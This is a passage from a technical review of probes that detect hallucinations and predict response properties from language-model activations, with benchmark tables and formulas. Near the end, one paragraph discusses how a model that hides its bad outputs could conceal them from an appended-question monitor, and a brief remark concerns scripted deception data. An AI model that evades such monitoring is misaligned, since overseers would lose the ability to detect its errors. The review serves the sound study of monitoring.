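| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
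| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model writes the passage again several times. The probes carried over to this test set's medical prompts and to mathematics problems, though the training data contained neither.

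Probes had the clearest advantage on long answers. The simpler methods did much better on trivia, where entropy even beat the linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.94 to 0.92. The trivia test was also fairly easy, because it kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. Servedio and colleagues' trivia test used the borderline cases that this one left out.

Asking the model takes less work than training a probe. Obeso and colleagues showed each model a sentence from its own response and asked whether it contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models for this task helped little.

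The best results in the table come from LoRA probes, which change the target model as well as reading its activations. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a way of retraining a model by training far fewer numbers. It keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, training only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with a rank of 16 have about 131,000 together. Obeso and colleagues added such matrices to the layers before the probe and trained them together with it. The target model therefore learns to produce activations that are easier for the probe to classify, and its text can change as well.

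With Llama-3.1-8B, the default LoRA training settings raised the AUROC on long factual answers from 0.85 to 0.89, but an LLM judge preferred the altered model's responses to the original's only 34% of the time. Adding a strong penalty for changes in the model's next-token probabilities raised that share to 53% and kept the AUROC at 0.89. So most of the gain is possible without making the model's responses worse.

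A more flexible probe is another option. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang used the labels that Obeso and colleagues released to train a small neural network on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The network had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe. But at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of correct entities, it found 70% of the hallucinated ones, barely more than the linear probe's 69%. The paper's accuracy figures are identical to its AUROCs, which is probably a mistake and a reason to treat these numbers with some caution.

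### Transfer between lengths and between models

Short answers take much less work to label than long ones, so it would help if probes trained on them also worked on long text. Using Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. More trivia examples improved the probes but did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on trivia, so labels for long answers are more useful.

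Those labels can at least be shared between models. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of five models and tested it on the other four models' responses. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own responses. Probes on larger models did better overall, and errors by smaller models were easier to detect. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when trained on responses from Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on Mistral's own.

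This makes the data easier to reuse, but a model that reads another model's response receives only the text, not the activations that produced it. Much of what the probes detect must therefore come from the text and the reading model's own knowledge, rather than from an internal signal that the writing model is making something up.

### Labelling claims instead of entities

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "she moved to Lima in 1950". Labelling claims covers more kinds of error than labelling entities, since a claim can be false even if every name in it is real. But claims are linked less directly to tokens. One sentence can contain several claims that share a name, and a detector usually has to wait for the end of the sentence. *External Observers May See More Clearly* leaves out claim-level probes, such as those in Han and colleagues' *Simple Factuality Probes*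 (2025), because they give one score per claim and its comparison requires one per token.

Shelmanov and colleagues recorded which tokens each claim came from. They used GPT-4o to split responses into claims, then had it write out its reasoning before labelling each claim as supported, unsupported or unknown. Labelling 3,300 biographies cost about $100.

Their detector, an "uncertainty head", is a small transformer, the type of network that language models are built from. Its main input is attention weights rather than activations. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. The head also uses the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. To classify a claim, it processes the whole response with the claim's tokens marked, averages its outputs over those tokens and classifies the result. This adds about 5% to the time needed to generate and score a response,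 not counting the time spent extracting claims.

They trained the head on biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct and measured PR-AUC, which summarises the precision of a detector's flags at every level of recall. Guessing scores roughly the share of claims that are wrong, so these figures are not comparable with AUROCs:

| Method | Biographies | Cities | Films | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
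| Best method without training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty head | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which reads activations, may have scored lower partly because of dilution, since Shelmanov and colleagues took a plain mean of its scores over the tokens of a claim. But activations also did worse as inputs to their own head, which scored 0.58 on held-out biographies with activations alone and 0.64 with attention weights and probabilities. Adding activations to the latter lowered the score to 0.59. They think activations contain so much information about the subject of a text that a detector soon starts to memorise its training examples.

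This result seriously challenges the assumption that activations are the best place to look for errors, but it comes from one model and one kind of training text. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test claims, so a detector that learned GPT-4o's mistakes would be scored as correct when it repeated them.

### How many flags would be right

An AUROC of 0.90 sounds high, but a user sees individual flags. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of the correct entities, Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probe found 72% of the hallucinated entities in long factual answers by Llama-3.3-70B, and the linear probe found 65%. Call it 70%, and suppose that 100 of 1,000 entities are wrong. The probe flags 70 of those and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so

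precision = 70 / (70 + 90) ≈ 44%

More than half the flags would be mistaken. If 27% of the entities were wrong, as with the claims in the Mistral biographies, the precision would be 72%, and if 5% were wrong, it would be 27%. The better the model, the less a reader can trust each flag, unless the probe also improves. In the biography with twenty true statements and three false ones, a detector with these rates would flag about two of the false statements and two of the true ones. These figures also depend on the automatic labels being correct.

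Obeso and colleagues used such flags to make Llama-3.3-70B stop and decline to answer whenever a token scored above 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 28% to 50%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76% to 19%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9%, and right answers fell from 21% to 10%. Obeso and colleagues consider this trade-off impractical for real use, although it might suit a setting where a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer.

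### Errors that have no span of their own

Some statements are false because they wrongly connect real things. One response in Obeso and colleagues' data attributes the US Senate's failure to ratify something to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson. The Senate and the senator are both real, so if the statement is false, neither name is the error. In such cases Claude often marked the whole phrase. This catches errors that a strict definition of an entity would miss, but it makes "entity" a looser term.

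Faulty reasoning is harder to mark because the mistake can lie in the step between two sentences, as when a conclusion doesn't follow from correct premises. The probes' AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.88 on mathematics suggest that they respond to more than invented names. But the mathematics labels covered only the final answer, and each response was given the score of its highest-scoring token, so the result doesn't show that a probe can find the step that went wrong.

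Labelling spans as right or wrong doesn't capture omissions or tone, and it can miss intent. An answer written to mislead may consist entirely of true statements, and a judge that checked them one by one would mark them all correct.

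## Predicting a property of the whole response

Researchers can use a single label that exists for any response, however it is worded, instead of labelling a long answer piece by piece. They have used the agreement between repeated answers to the same question, attributes such as length, and the answer to a yes/no question about the finished text. An ordinary probe can predict any of these, but each label leaves out most of what the response contains.

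### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses semantic entropy to find arbitrary errors, which are wrong answers that can change with the random seed. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

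The method samples several answers, usually ten, and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. A language model, or a smaller model trained for the purpose, makes this judgement. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Suppose a model is asked ten times when someone moved to Lima, and answers 1950 six times, 1952 three times and 1949 once. Then

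H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, however they were worded, and ten that all differed in meaning would give 2.30.

This number is 0.90 whether the person moved in 1950, in 1952 or in some other year, because it depends on how the answers are grouped and not on which one is correct. If the three answers were "March 1950" instead of 1952, they would imply "1950", but "1950" would not imply them, so the two would stay in separate groups and H would still be 0.90. Someone who cared only about the year would group nine answers together and get 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and the method treated this as uncertainty.

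Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed from the exact wording averaged 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the model's final activations. The answers were about one sentence long.

Longer text is a problem because two accurate biographies can cover different facts. Ten of them could form ten groups and have the maximum entropy even if none contained an error. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. This method no longer gives the whole response a single label. It also takes much more computation, since a biography with 22 claims would need at least 66 extra answers.

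### Probes for semantic entropy

Even for short answers, generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with 41% fewer samples on average, which would reduce ten to about six. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues train a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single activation, so no sampling is needed after training.

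For each training question, the model wrote its most likely answer, and its activations were stored at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer. Ten more answers were then sampled to compute semantic entropy (H), which is higher when the answers vary more in meaning. Each question was labelled high or low, using the cut-off that kept the H values in each group closest to that group's average. A linear probe learned to predict this label from the stored activations. The training doesn't require correct answers, so it can use any collection of questions. But a question just above the cut-off gets the same label as one whose ten answers all differ in meaning.

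The probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the dataset. They did only slightly worse at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Some of this success came from the type of question. A yes/no question allows about two meanings, which limits H to roughly 0.69. On a biomedical dataset with many such questions, a probe could therefore do well just by recognising them. Kossen and colleagues think this explains very high scores there for Llama-2-7B, even in early layers.

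Kossen and colleagues also compared the entropy probes with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. The two did about equally well at finding wrong answers on the tasks they were trained on. On new tasks, the entropy probes' AUROC was higher by 0.02 to 0.11 on average, depending on the model and answer length, though sampling ten answers still worked better. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. These results are from 2024, on models such as Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, and the "long" answers averaged only about 100 characters.

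Two papers build on similar ideas. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) trains probes to distinguish high from low semantic entropy in a system that answers questions after a web search. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) predicts the probability of one meaning, summed over all its wordings. This keeps some of the information that entropy loses. In the Lima example, the probability would be 0.6 for 1950 and 0.1 for 1949, while the entropy H is 0.90 for the whole set.

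### Errors that a model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives an example in which a model had to divide a third by a half. The correct answer is two-thirds, but the model divided 3 by 0.5 in every sample and got 6, so the entropy was 0.0.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if fifteen sampled answers all meant the same as the model's most likely answer, and that answer was wrong. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two sets of questions:

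| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on correctness | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The low scores for semantic entropy are almost guaranteed by its definition, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their agreement. The decline in the correctness probes is more informative, because they don't depend on agreement. Adding a probe on a second model that read the same answer helped, probably because different models tend to repeat different errors. A probe trained to predict entropy can't be fixed this way, because the more accurately it predicts entropy, the more confidently it will give these errors a low score.

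Self-consistent errors may also make up a larger share of all errors as models get larger. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

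Reasoning seems to make errors more alike as well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On one set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the 8B model. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, but agreement between samples is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the wrong answers agree too. Althoubi tested majority voting rather than semantic entropy, though the same argument should apply to both.

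### Predicting the response from the prompt

Semantic entropy can be predicted before the model writes its first word, and the same may be true of other properties. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes on a prompt's activations to predict six attributes of the response:

| Attribute | Prompts | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Length | General requests | Number of tokens |
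| Reasoning steps | Maths problems | Number of steps |
| Character | First sentence of a story | Which of four animals the model adds |
| Multiple-choice answer | Common-sense questions, explanation first | Option A to E |
| Answer confidence | Medical and science questions | Whether the chosen option is correct |
| Factual consistency | True and false statements | Whether the model's verdict is correct |

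The experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the base version of each. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones for the instruction-tuned models, and less strongly for the base models. On the other four attributes, the probes beat random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for the animal, 20% for the multiple-choice answer and 50% for the other two. They also beat it, by a smaller margin, on a second dataset for each task.

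Dong and colleagues describe this as planning, but random guessing is too weak a baseline for that conclusion. They always had the models pick the most likely next token, so the prompt fully determined each response, and every attribute could in principle be predicted from the prompt's text. A maths problem with more conditions usually takes more steps, and a story that opens beside a pond is likely to continue with a duck or a frog. A probe could use such cues to beat random guessing even if the activations contained no plan.

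To get more data, Dong and colleagues added examples that contained part of the response as well as the prompt. They cut these responses off a few tokens before the animal or the answer appeared and used the activations at that point. They included these examples in both the training and test sets. When a model explains its reasoning before choosing an option, the explanation may already reveal the choice.

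Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at evenly spaced points in a response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret this as a model making an overall plan, then working word by word, then returning to the plan. As with the previous result, the late rise could also come from the text written so far.

### Testing the prompt as an explanation

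A fairer test compares a probe with a predictor that sees only the text of the prompt. Such comparisons exist for length, because companies that run language models can save time by handling short requests first. Yan, Zhong and Li (2026), in *LEAP*, trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt and compared it with three predictors that read the prompt's text. The table shows rank correlations between predicted and actual length, where 1 means that the predicted order is exactly right and 0 means that it is unrelated:

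| Model | Requests | Best text predictor | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 0.875 | 0.955 |
| | ShareGPT | 0.733 | 0.900 |
| | LMSYS | 0.848 | 0.932 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | 0.865 | 0.942 |
| | ShareGPT | 0.699 | 0.850 |
| | LMSYS | 0.785 | 0.922 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Alpaca | 0.852 | 0.931 |
| | ShareGPT | 0.646 | 0.784 |
| | LMSYS | 0.808 | 0.896 |

The text alone predicts much of the order, so a large part of the apparent planning signal for length can be explained without assuming that the model plans. The probe did better than the text predictors in all nine cases, which suggests that the activations contain useful information those predictors missed.

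But the text predictors were language models with 110 to 185 million parameters, while the probe used the activations of models with 7 or 8 billion. The larger models may simply extract more information from the prompt. The probe also had the advantage of training on lengths from repeated samples, which only one of the text predictors shared. A cleaner test would train the same probe on the activations of another 8B model that reads the prompt but doesn't write the response.

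In *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted the length of responses by GPT-4 and Claude 2. Those models' activations are not public, so the researchers presumably used another model's. Their method still had a lower average error than the alternatives they tried, at 87 tokens for GPT-4 compared with 96 for the next best. This suggests that the predictions relied on an understanding of the prompt rather than a plan inside the model that wrote the response. The evidence is not strong, however, because the same method came last when Yan and colleagues tested it, with rank correlations of 0.10 to 0.55.

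The accuracy of length probes can also depend on the kind of prompt. When Yan and colleagues trained their probe on LMSYS conversations and tested it on non-English requests, the rank correlation was 0.50. It rose to 0.82 when they kept updating the probe with the lengths of completed responses.

A probe on the prompt cannot distinguish between responses to the same prompt, because the prompt's activations are identical each time even when random sampling makes the responses differ. If one response has 100 tokens and the next has 900, the probe gives both the same prediction. Xie and colleagues show that lengths can vary widely for a single prompt, and they update their estimate as the model writes. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) builds its training targets from the range of lengths over repeated samples. Dong and colleagues, who used one response per prompt, suggest similar changes. Whether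 its labels come from one response per prompt or several, a probe on the prompt can predict only what the model tends to do.

Showing that a model plans requires an experiment that changes its activations. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning a word only if its activations encode the word in advance and this influences the text before it. Dong and colleagues leave the question of influence to future work. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that a good score from a more flexible probe would not answer that question.

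Plans for particular words also seem to be uncommon in ordinary text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used linear probes to predict tokens at increasing distances ahead. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline based only on token frequency. Rhymes are an exception, and *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning for them in a wide range of open models. Prompt activations can therefore contain rough information about length or difficulty without containing the upcoming sentences.

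*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) tries to predict the answer's activations, rather than a chosen attribute such as length, before the answer's first token. The predicted activations keep more information than a single label would, but someone still has to interpret them.

### Asking a question about the finished text

In a closed-ended task, researchers know which token to probe, and they can create such a token for any text by adding a question to the end. Tillman and Mossing (2025) did this with a version of GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. After each passage, they told the model to answer yes or no to a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the last token before the answer. To answer, the model has to combine relevant information from the whole passage, so it does the pooling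 itself.

They tested the method on passages that experts labelled for harassment and violence, on film reviews labelled positive or negative, and on the model's own answers to SimpleQA questions. They compared it with a plain probe on the last token of the text, with the model's own answer, and with probes on sparse autoencoder features.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild an activation h from a long list of numbers, called features, of which nearly all are zero:

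f = TopK(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. Because only a few features can be active for each token, each feature tends to represent something more specific than a single number in h does. Tillman and Mossing's autoencoder had about 512,000 features, with 64 active per token. They took each feature's highest value across all the tokens in a passage, then trained a linear probe on the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes.

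Taking the maximum suits these features because each is usually zero, so a high value anywhere in the text means that what the feature represents has appeared. The numbers in a raw activation have no such meaning, and taking their maximum made plain probes worse. Taking the maximum also hurt performance on film reviews when labels were scarce, probably because the last token already captured the sentiment and the other tokens mostly added noise.

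| Method | Labels needed | Extra cost for each text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | None | Reading the text again with the question | Good baseline, but much worse than probes on SimpleQA |
| Plain probe | Many | Almost none | Weakest probe overall, but improves steadily with more labels |
| Autoencoder probe | Many | Running the autoencoder | Usually better than the plain probe |
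| Appended-question probe | Fewest of the probes | Reading the text again with the question | Best with few labels, similar to the autoencoder probe with many |

The autoencoder also has to be trained in advance, in this case on activations from more than 140 billion tokens. Tillman and Mossing cite two less favourable studies, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, in which probes on autoencoder features rarely beat the best alternative.

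Combining the methods helped little. Adding the model's own answer to the appended-question probe worked about as well as the better of the two alone, and using autoencoder features with an appended question was not much better than using either alone. Showing the model up to 32 labelled examples before asking didn't improve its own answers, and made them worse on harassment and violence.

When a model checks a text for several properties, it has less to read if the questions come after the text. Suppose a company checks a 1,000-token conversation for ten properties, with a 20-token question for each. If each question comes before the text, the model has to read the text ten times, or about 10,200 tokens including the questions. If the questions come after it, the model can read the text once and reuse the result, which brings the total to 1,200 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that placing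 a question only at the end worked almost as well as mentioning the property at both ends.

They also tested transfer to other languages and conversation formats, for both harassment and violence. The appended-question probes did at least as well as plain probes in all four cases, while the autoencoder probes did worse in two.

The SimpleQA result needs more caution. For each question, Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers and kept the question only if all five were right or all five were wrong. The label therefore depends only on the question, so a probe could score well by learning which kinds of question are hard, without checking the answer. The model's own yes/no answer doesn't benefit from this training, which may explain part of the probes' large lead.

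Tillman and Mossing point out that the comparison may also be unfair to the model's answer, because they put little work into wording the questions and didn't let the model reason before it answered. They also didn't compare probes with a model trained specifically for the task, though they mention that a much smaller moderation model, trained on more data, did as well as their best methods or slightly better.

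An appended question can at least cover properties that aren't located in any span of the text, such as whether an answer about a medicine leaves out an important risk. Tillman and Mossing did not test questions like this, and training the probe would still require correctly labelled examples. The yes-or-no answer also gives little information about the text. It is yes for both one violent sentence and ten pages of violence, and it doesn't reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about.

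The question poses a further risk if a model has learned to hide its bad outputs. It reveals what the monitor is meant to detect, and the model that answers may be the one that wrote the text. Tillman and Mossing warn that the question could then trigger the same concealment in the activations the probe reads. A plain probe adds no text, so it can't trigger this behaviour.

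## How probes trained on short benchmarks perform on open-ended text

Short answers are easier to label than long ones, but when Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes on short trivia answers, the probes scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of transfer with many more kinds of input and larger changes of subject and format.

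### The features

Srey and colleagues used seven benchmarks of three types: short questions (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes/no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC). Five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered about 1,000 questions from each. For every answer, the researchers computed 19 features, each a set of numbers taken from the model's internal workings or output probabilities. They then trained a separate linear probe on each feature to predict whether the answer was correct. Earlier papers often changed the feature, the training data and the test at once, which made their results hard to compare.

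These five features matter most for what follows:

| Feature | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Last-token activation | The final layer's activation at the last token of the answer |
| Mean activation | The average activation over all tokens and layers |
| Lookback ratio | How much each attention head attends to the prompt rather than the answer |
| Layer-wise top ten | The ten highest next-token probabilities at every layer |
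| Internal variance | Two measures of how much the layers differ, plus entropy |

An attention head is one of the parallel units that set attention weights within a layer. For each head, the lookback ratio is

R = A_prompt / (A_prompt + A_answer)

where each A is the average attention per token. If a head gives each prompt token a weight of 0.03 and each earlier answer token 0.01, R is 0.75. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 of these ratios, each averaged over the answer.

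Internal variance consists of only three numbers. The first, circular variance, is 1 minus the length of the vector you get by scaling each layer's average activation to length 1 and averaging the results. It is 0 if the layers' average activations all point in the same direction, and about 0.29 if half of them point at right angles to the other half. The second, the covariance determinant, is larger when the layers' activations are more spread out and less alike. The third is the entropy of the next-token probabilities.

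### Transfer between benchmarks

The table shows AUROCs for probes tested on the benchmark they were trained on, on another benchmark of the same type, and on a benchmark of a different type. The first column averages over all five models, and the other two are for Qwen3-8B:

| Feature | Same benchmark | Same type | Different type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token activation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
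| Mean activation | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Layer-wise top ten | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Covariance determinant alone | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Entropy alone | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The lookback ratio transferred perfectly from one set of short questions to another, but it was almost useless when the type of task changed. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks improved results for some of the weaker features but generally made transfer worse.

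Srey and colleagues conclude that structured features, which summarise the model's internal workings in fewer numbers, are more robust than raw activations. For transfer between task types, most of the evidence for this comes from one kind of structured feature, internal variance. Another kind, the layer-wise top ten, did worse than either kind of raw activation.

In the last two rows of the table, one feature improves on unfamiliar data and the other falls below chance. When a feature is a single number, a linear probe can affect AUROC only through the sign it learns, which determines whether high values mean right or wrong. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different benchmarks sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. The average AUROC of 0.42 therefore suggests that the probes often learned the wrong sign for the new task.

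### Transfer to long text

For the open-ended test, three of the models wrote up to 512 tokens about each of 500 subjects. The subjects covered nine domains: two sets of biographies, plus artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite split the texts into claims, which GPT-5.4-Mini then labelled. Each model had roughly 500 to 1,000 claims per domain.

Srey and colleagues compared probes trained on all seven benchmarks with probes trained on 256 claims from the first set of biographies, and with scores that need no training. These are average AUROCs over the other eight domains:

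| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on biographies* | | | |
| Last-token activation | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Internal variance | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| *Trained on benchmarks* | | | |
| Last-token activation | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Layer-wise top ten | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Internal variance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
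| *No training* | | | |
| Entropy | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Energy | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Energy is a score computed from the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities.

On Qwen3-8B, the last-token probe trained on biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from the same set, but only 0.62 in the other domains. Doubling the number of training claims from 128 to 256 raised the AUROC within the set from 0.72 to 0.78, but only from 0.61 to 0.62 in the other domains.

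Entropy, one of the three numbers in internal variance, needs no training and can be computed from the model's token probabilities. On this test, it did as well as, or slightly better than, a probe trained on 7,000 labelled benchmark answers that combined entropy with the other two numbers, which measure how the layers differ. The layer-wise top ten scored slightly higher than entropy on Qwen3-8B, by less than the standard error of either score, and much lower on Llama.

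Scores also varied widely between domains, which the averages don't show. With Qwen3-8B, the benchmark-trained probe on the layer-wise top ten had an AUROC of 0.80 for films and 0.62 for events. Some scores are very uncertain because there were few errors. For example, only about 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books were labelled wrong.

An AUROC of 0.68 is low for flagging individual claims. If the scores of right and wrong claims follow normal distributions with the same spread, a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of the correct claims finds about 27% of the wrong ones, compared with about 70% for Obeso and colleagues' probes trained on long answers. About a fifth of Qwen3-8B's claims in the eight domains were labelled wrong, so among 1,000 claims, the probe would correctly flag 54 and wrongly flag 80 at this cut-off.

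Some of the probes' weakness may come from the experiment's design. The last-token feature always uses the final layer, while much of the earlier work on truth directions found middle layers more useful. The labelling also changed along with the subject. GPT-5.4-Mini had reference evidence when it labelled the first set of biographies, but not when it labelled the other eight domains. It accepted 33% of Qwen3-8B's claims in the first set of biographies and 67% in the second. The two sets also covered different people, so the labelling may not explain the whole gap, but the drop from 0.78 to 0.62 can't be attributed to the change of domain alone.

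### How reliable the labels were

Srey and colleagues had a person label 100 answers from each of the three short-question benchmarks and compared the results with automatic labels. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. The percentages in brackets show plain agreement:

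| Labelling method | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.68 (85%) | 0.23 (55%) | 0.76 (95%) |
| AlignScore | 0.73 (87%) | 0.22 (60%) | 0.76 (95%) |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.96 (98%) | 0.82 (94%) | 0.88 (97%) |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.94 (97%) | 0.70 (90%) | 0.92 (98%) |

AlignScore uses a trained model to judge whether two texts are consistent. It did little better than word overlap, and on SciQ both were close to useless.

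The two language models judged short answers about equally well, but they differed on claims from long texts, where Srey and colleagues checked a further 322 labels. Gemini tended to call claims true. In the sample about books it accepted every claim, which gave a kappa of 0. If 90% of a sample is correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time without finding any errors. GPT-5.4-Mini agreed with people more closely, so the researchers used it for the long texts.

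### Asking the model to reason first

Benchmark answers are usually a few words long, but asking for reasoning can make them more like open-ended text. Srey and colleagues compared three instructions on the multiple-choice benchmarks: give only the answer, write one sentence of reasoning first, or think step by step. Probes generally did worst with one sentence of reasoning. With longer reasoning, they recovered some of the loss and occasionally did as well as with direct answers. The models' own accuracy didn't fall, so the probes' decline can't be explained by the questions becoming harder for the models.

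Srey and colleagues suggest that a single sentence adds stock phrases but little information about correctness, and that long reasoning can dilute the signal when a feature averages over all tokens. To test for dilution, they averaged over only the answer's tokens in Gemma's responses to StrategyQA. This improved some activation-based features but made several probability-based ones much worse, so dilution is at best part of the explanation. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, reasoning improved both Gemma's answers and the probes.

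### Probes on text that another model wrote

Srey and colleagues also scored claims using the features and benchmark-trained probes of a different model from the one that wrote them. With Qwen3-4B's features, internal variance had an average AUROC of 0.69 on Qwen3-8B's claims, compared with 0.68 with Qwen3-8B's own features. On Gemma-3-12B's claims, features from Qwen3-4B, a model a third of Gemma's size, scored 0.63, while Gemma's own scored 0.59. Results varied with the pairing, and Gemma's lookback ratio scored only 0.44 on Qwen3-8B's claims.

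This is useful for monitoring models whose activations are not public. Like Obeso and colleagues' tests across models, it also suggests that much of what probes detect is in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* supports this, reporting that removing text that gave the behaviour away lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

Text that the model under study did not write is called off-policy. The experiment with Qwen3-4B trained probes on a model's own answers and tested them on off-policy text. The opposite problem is that a monitor may have to be trained on borrowed or scripted examples and then used on the model's own output. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on Mistral-Small-24B lost almost no performance when trained on Llama's responses, but both models were answering the same kinds of factual prompts. This result may not hold for behaviour such as deception, where scripted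 examples may differ from real ones in many ways.

### Why the directions don't carry over

The best explanation for the poor transfer comes from Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained linear probes on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and compared the probes' weight vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is

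cos θ = (w₁·w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

The cosine similarity between two probes' directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5. The probes trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both general-knowledge datasets, scored above 0.7 and transferred well to each other. Across all pairs, similarity explained about 35% of the variation in how much AUROC fell.

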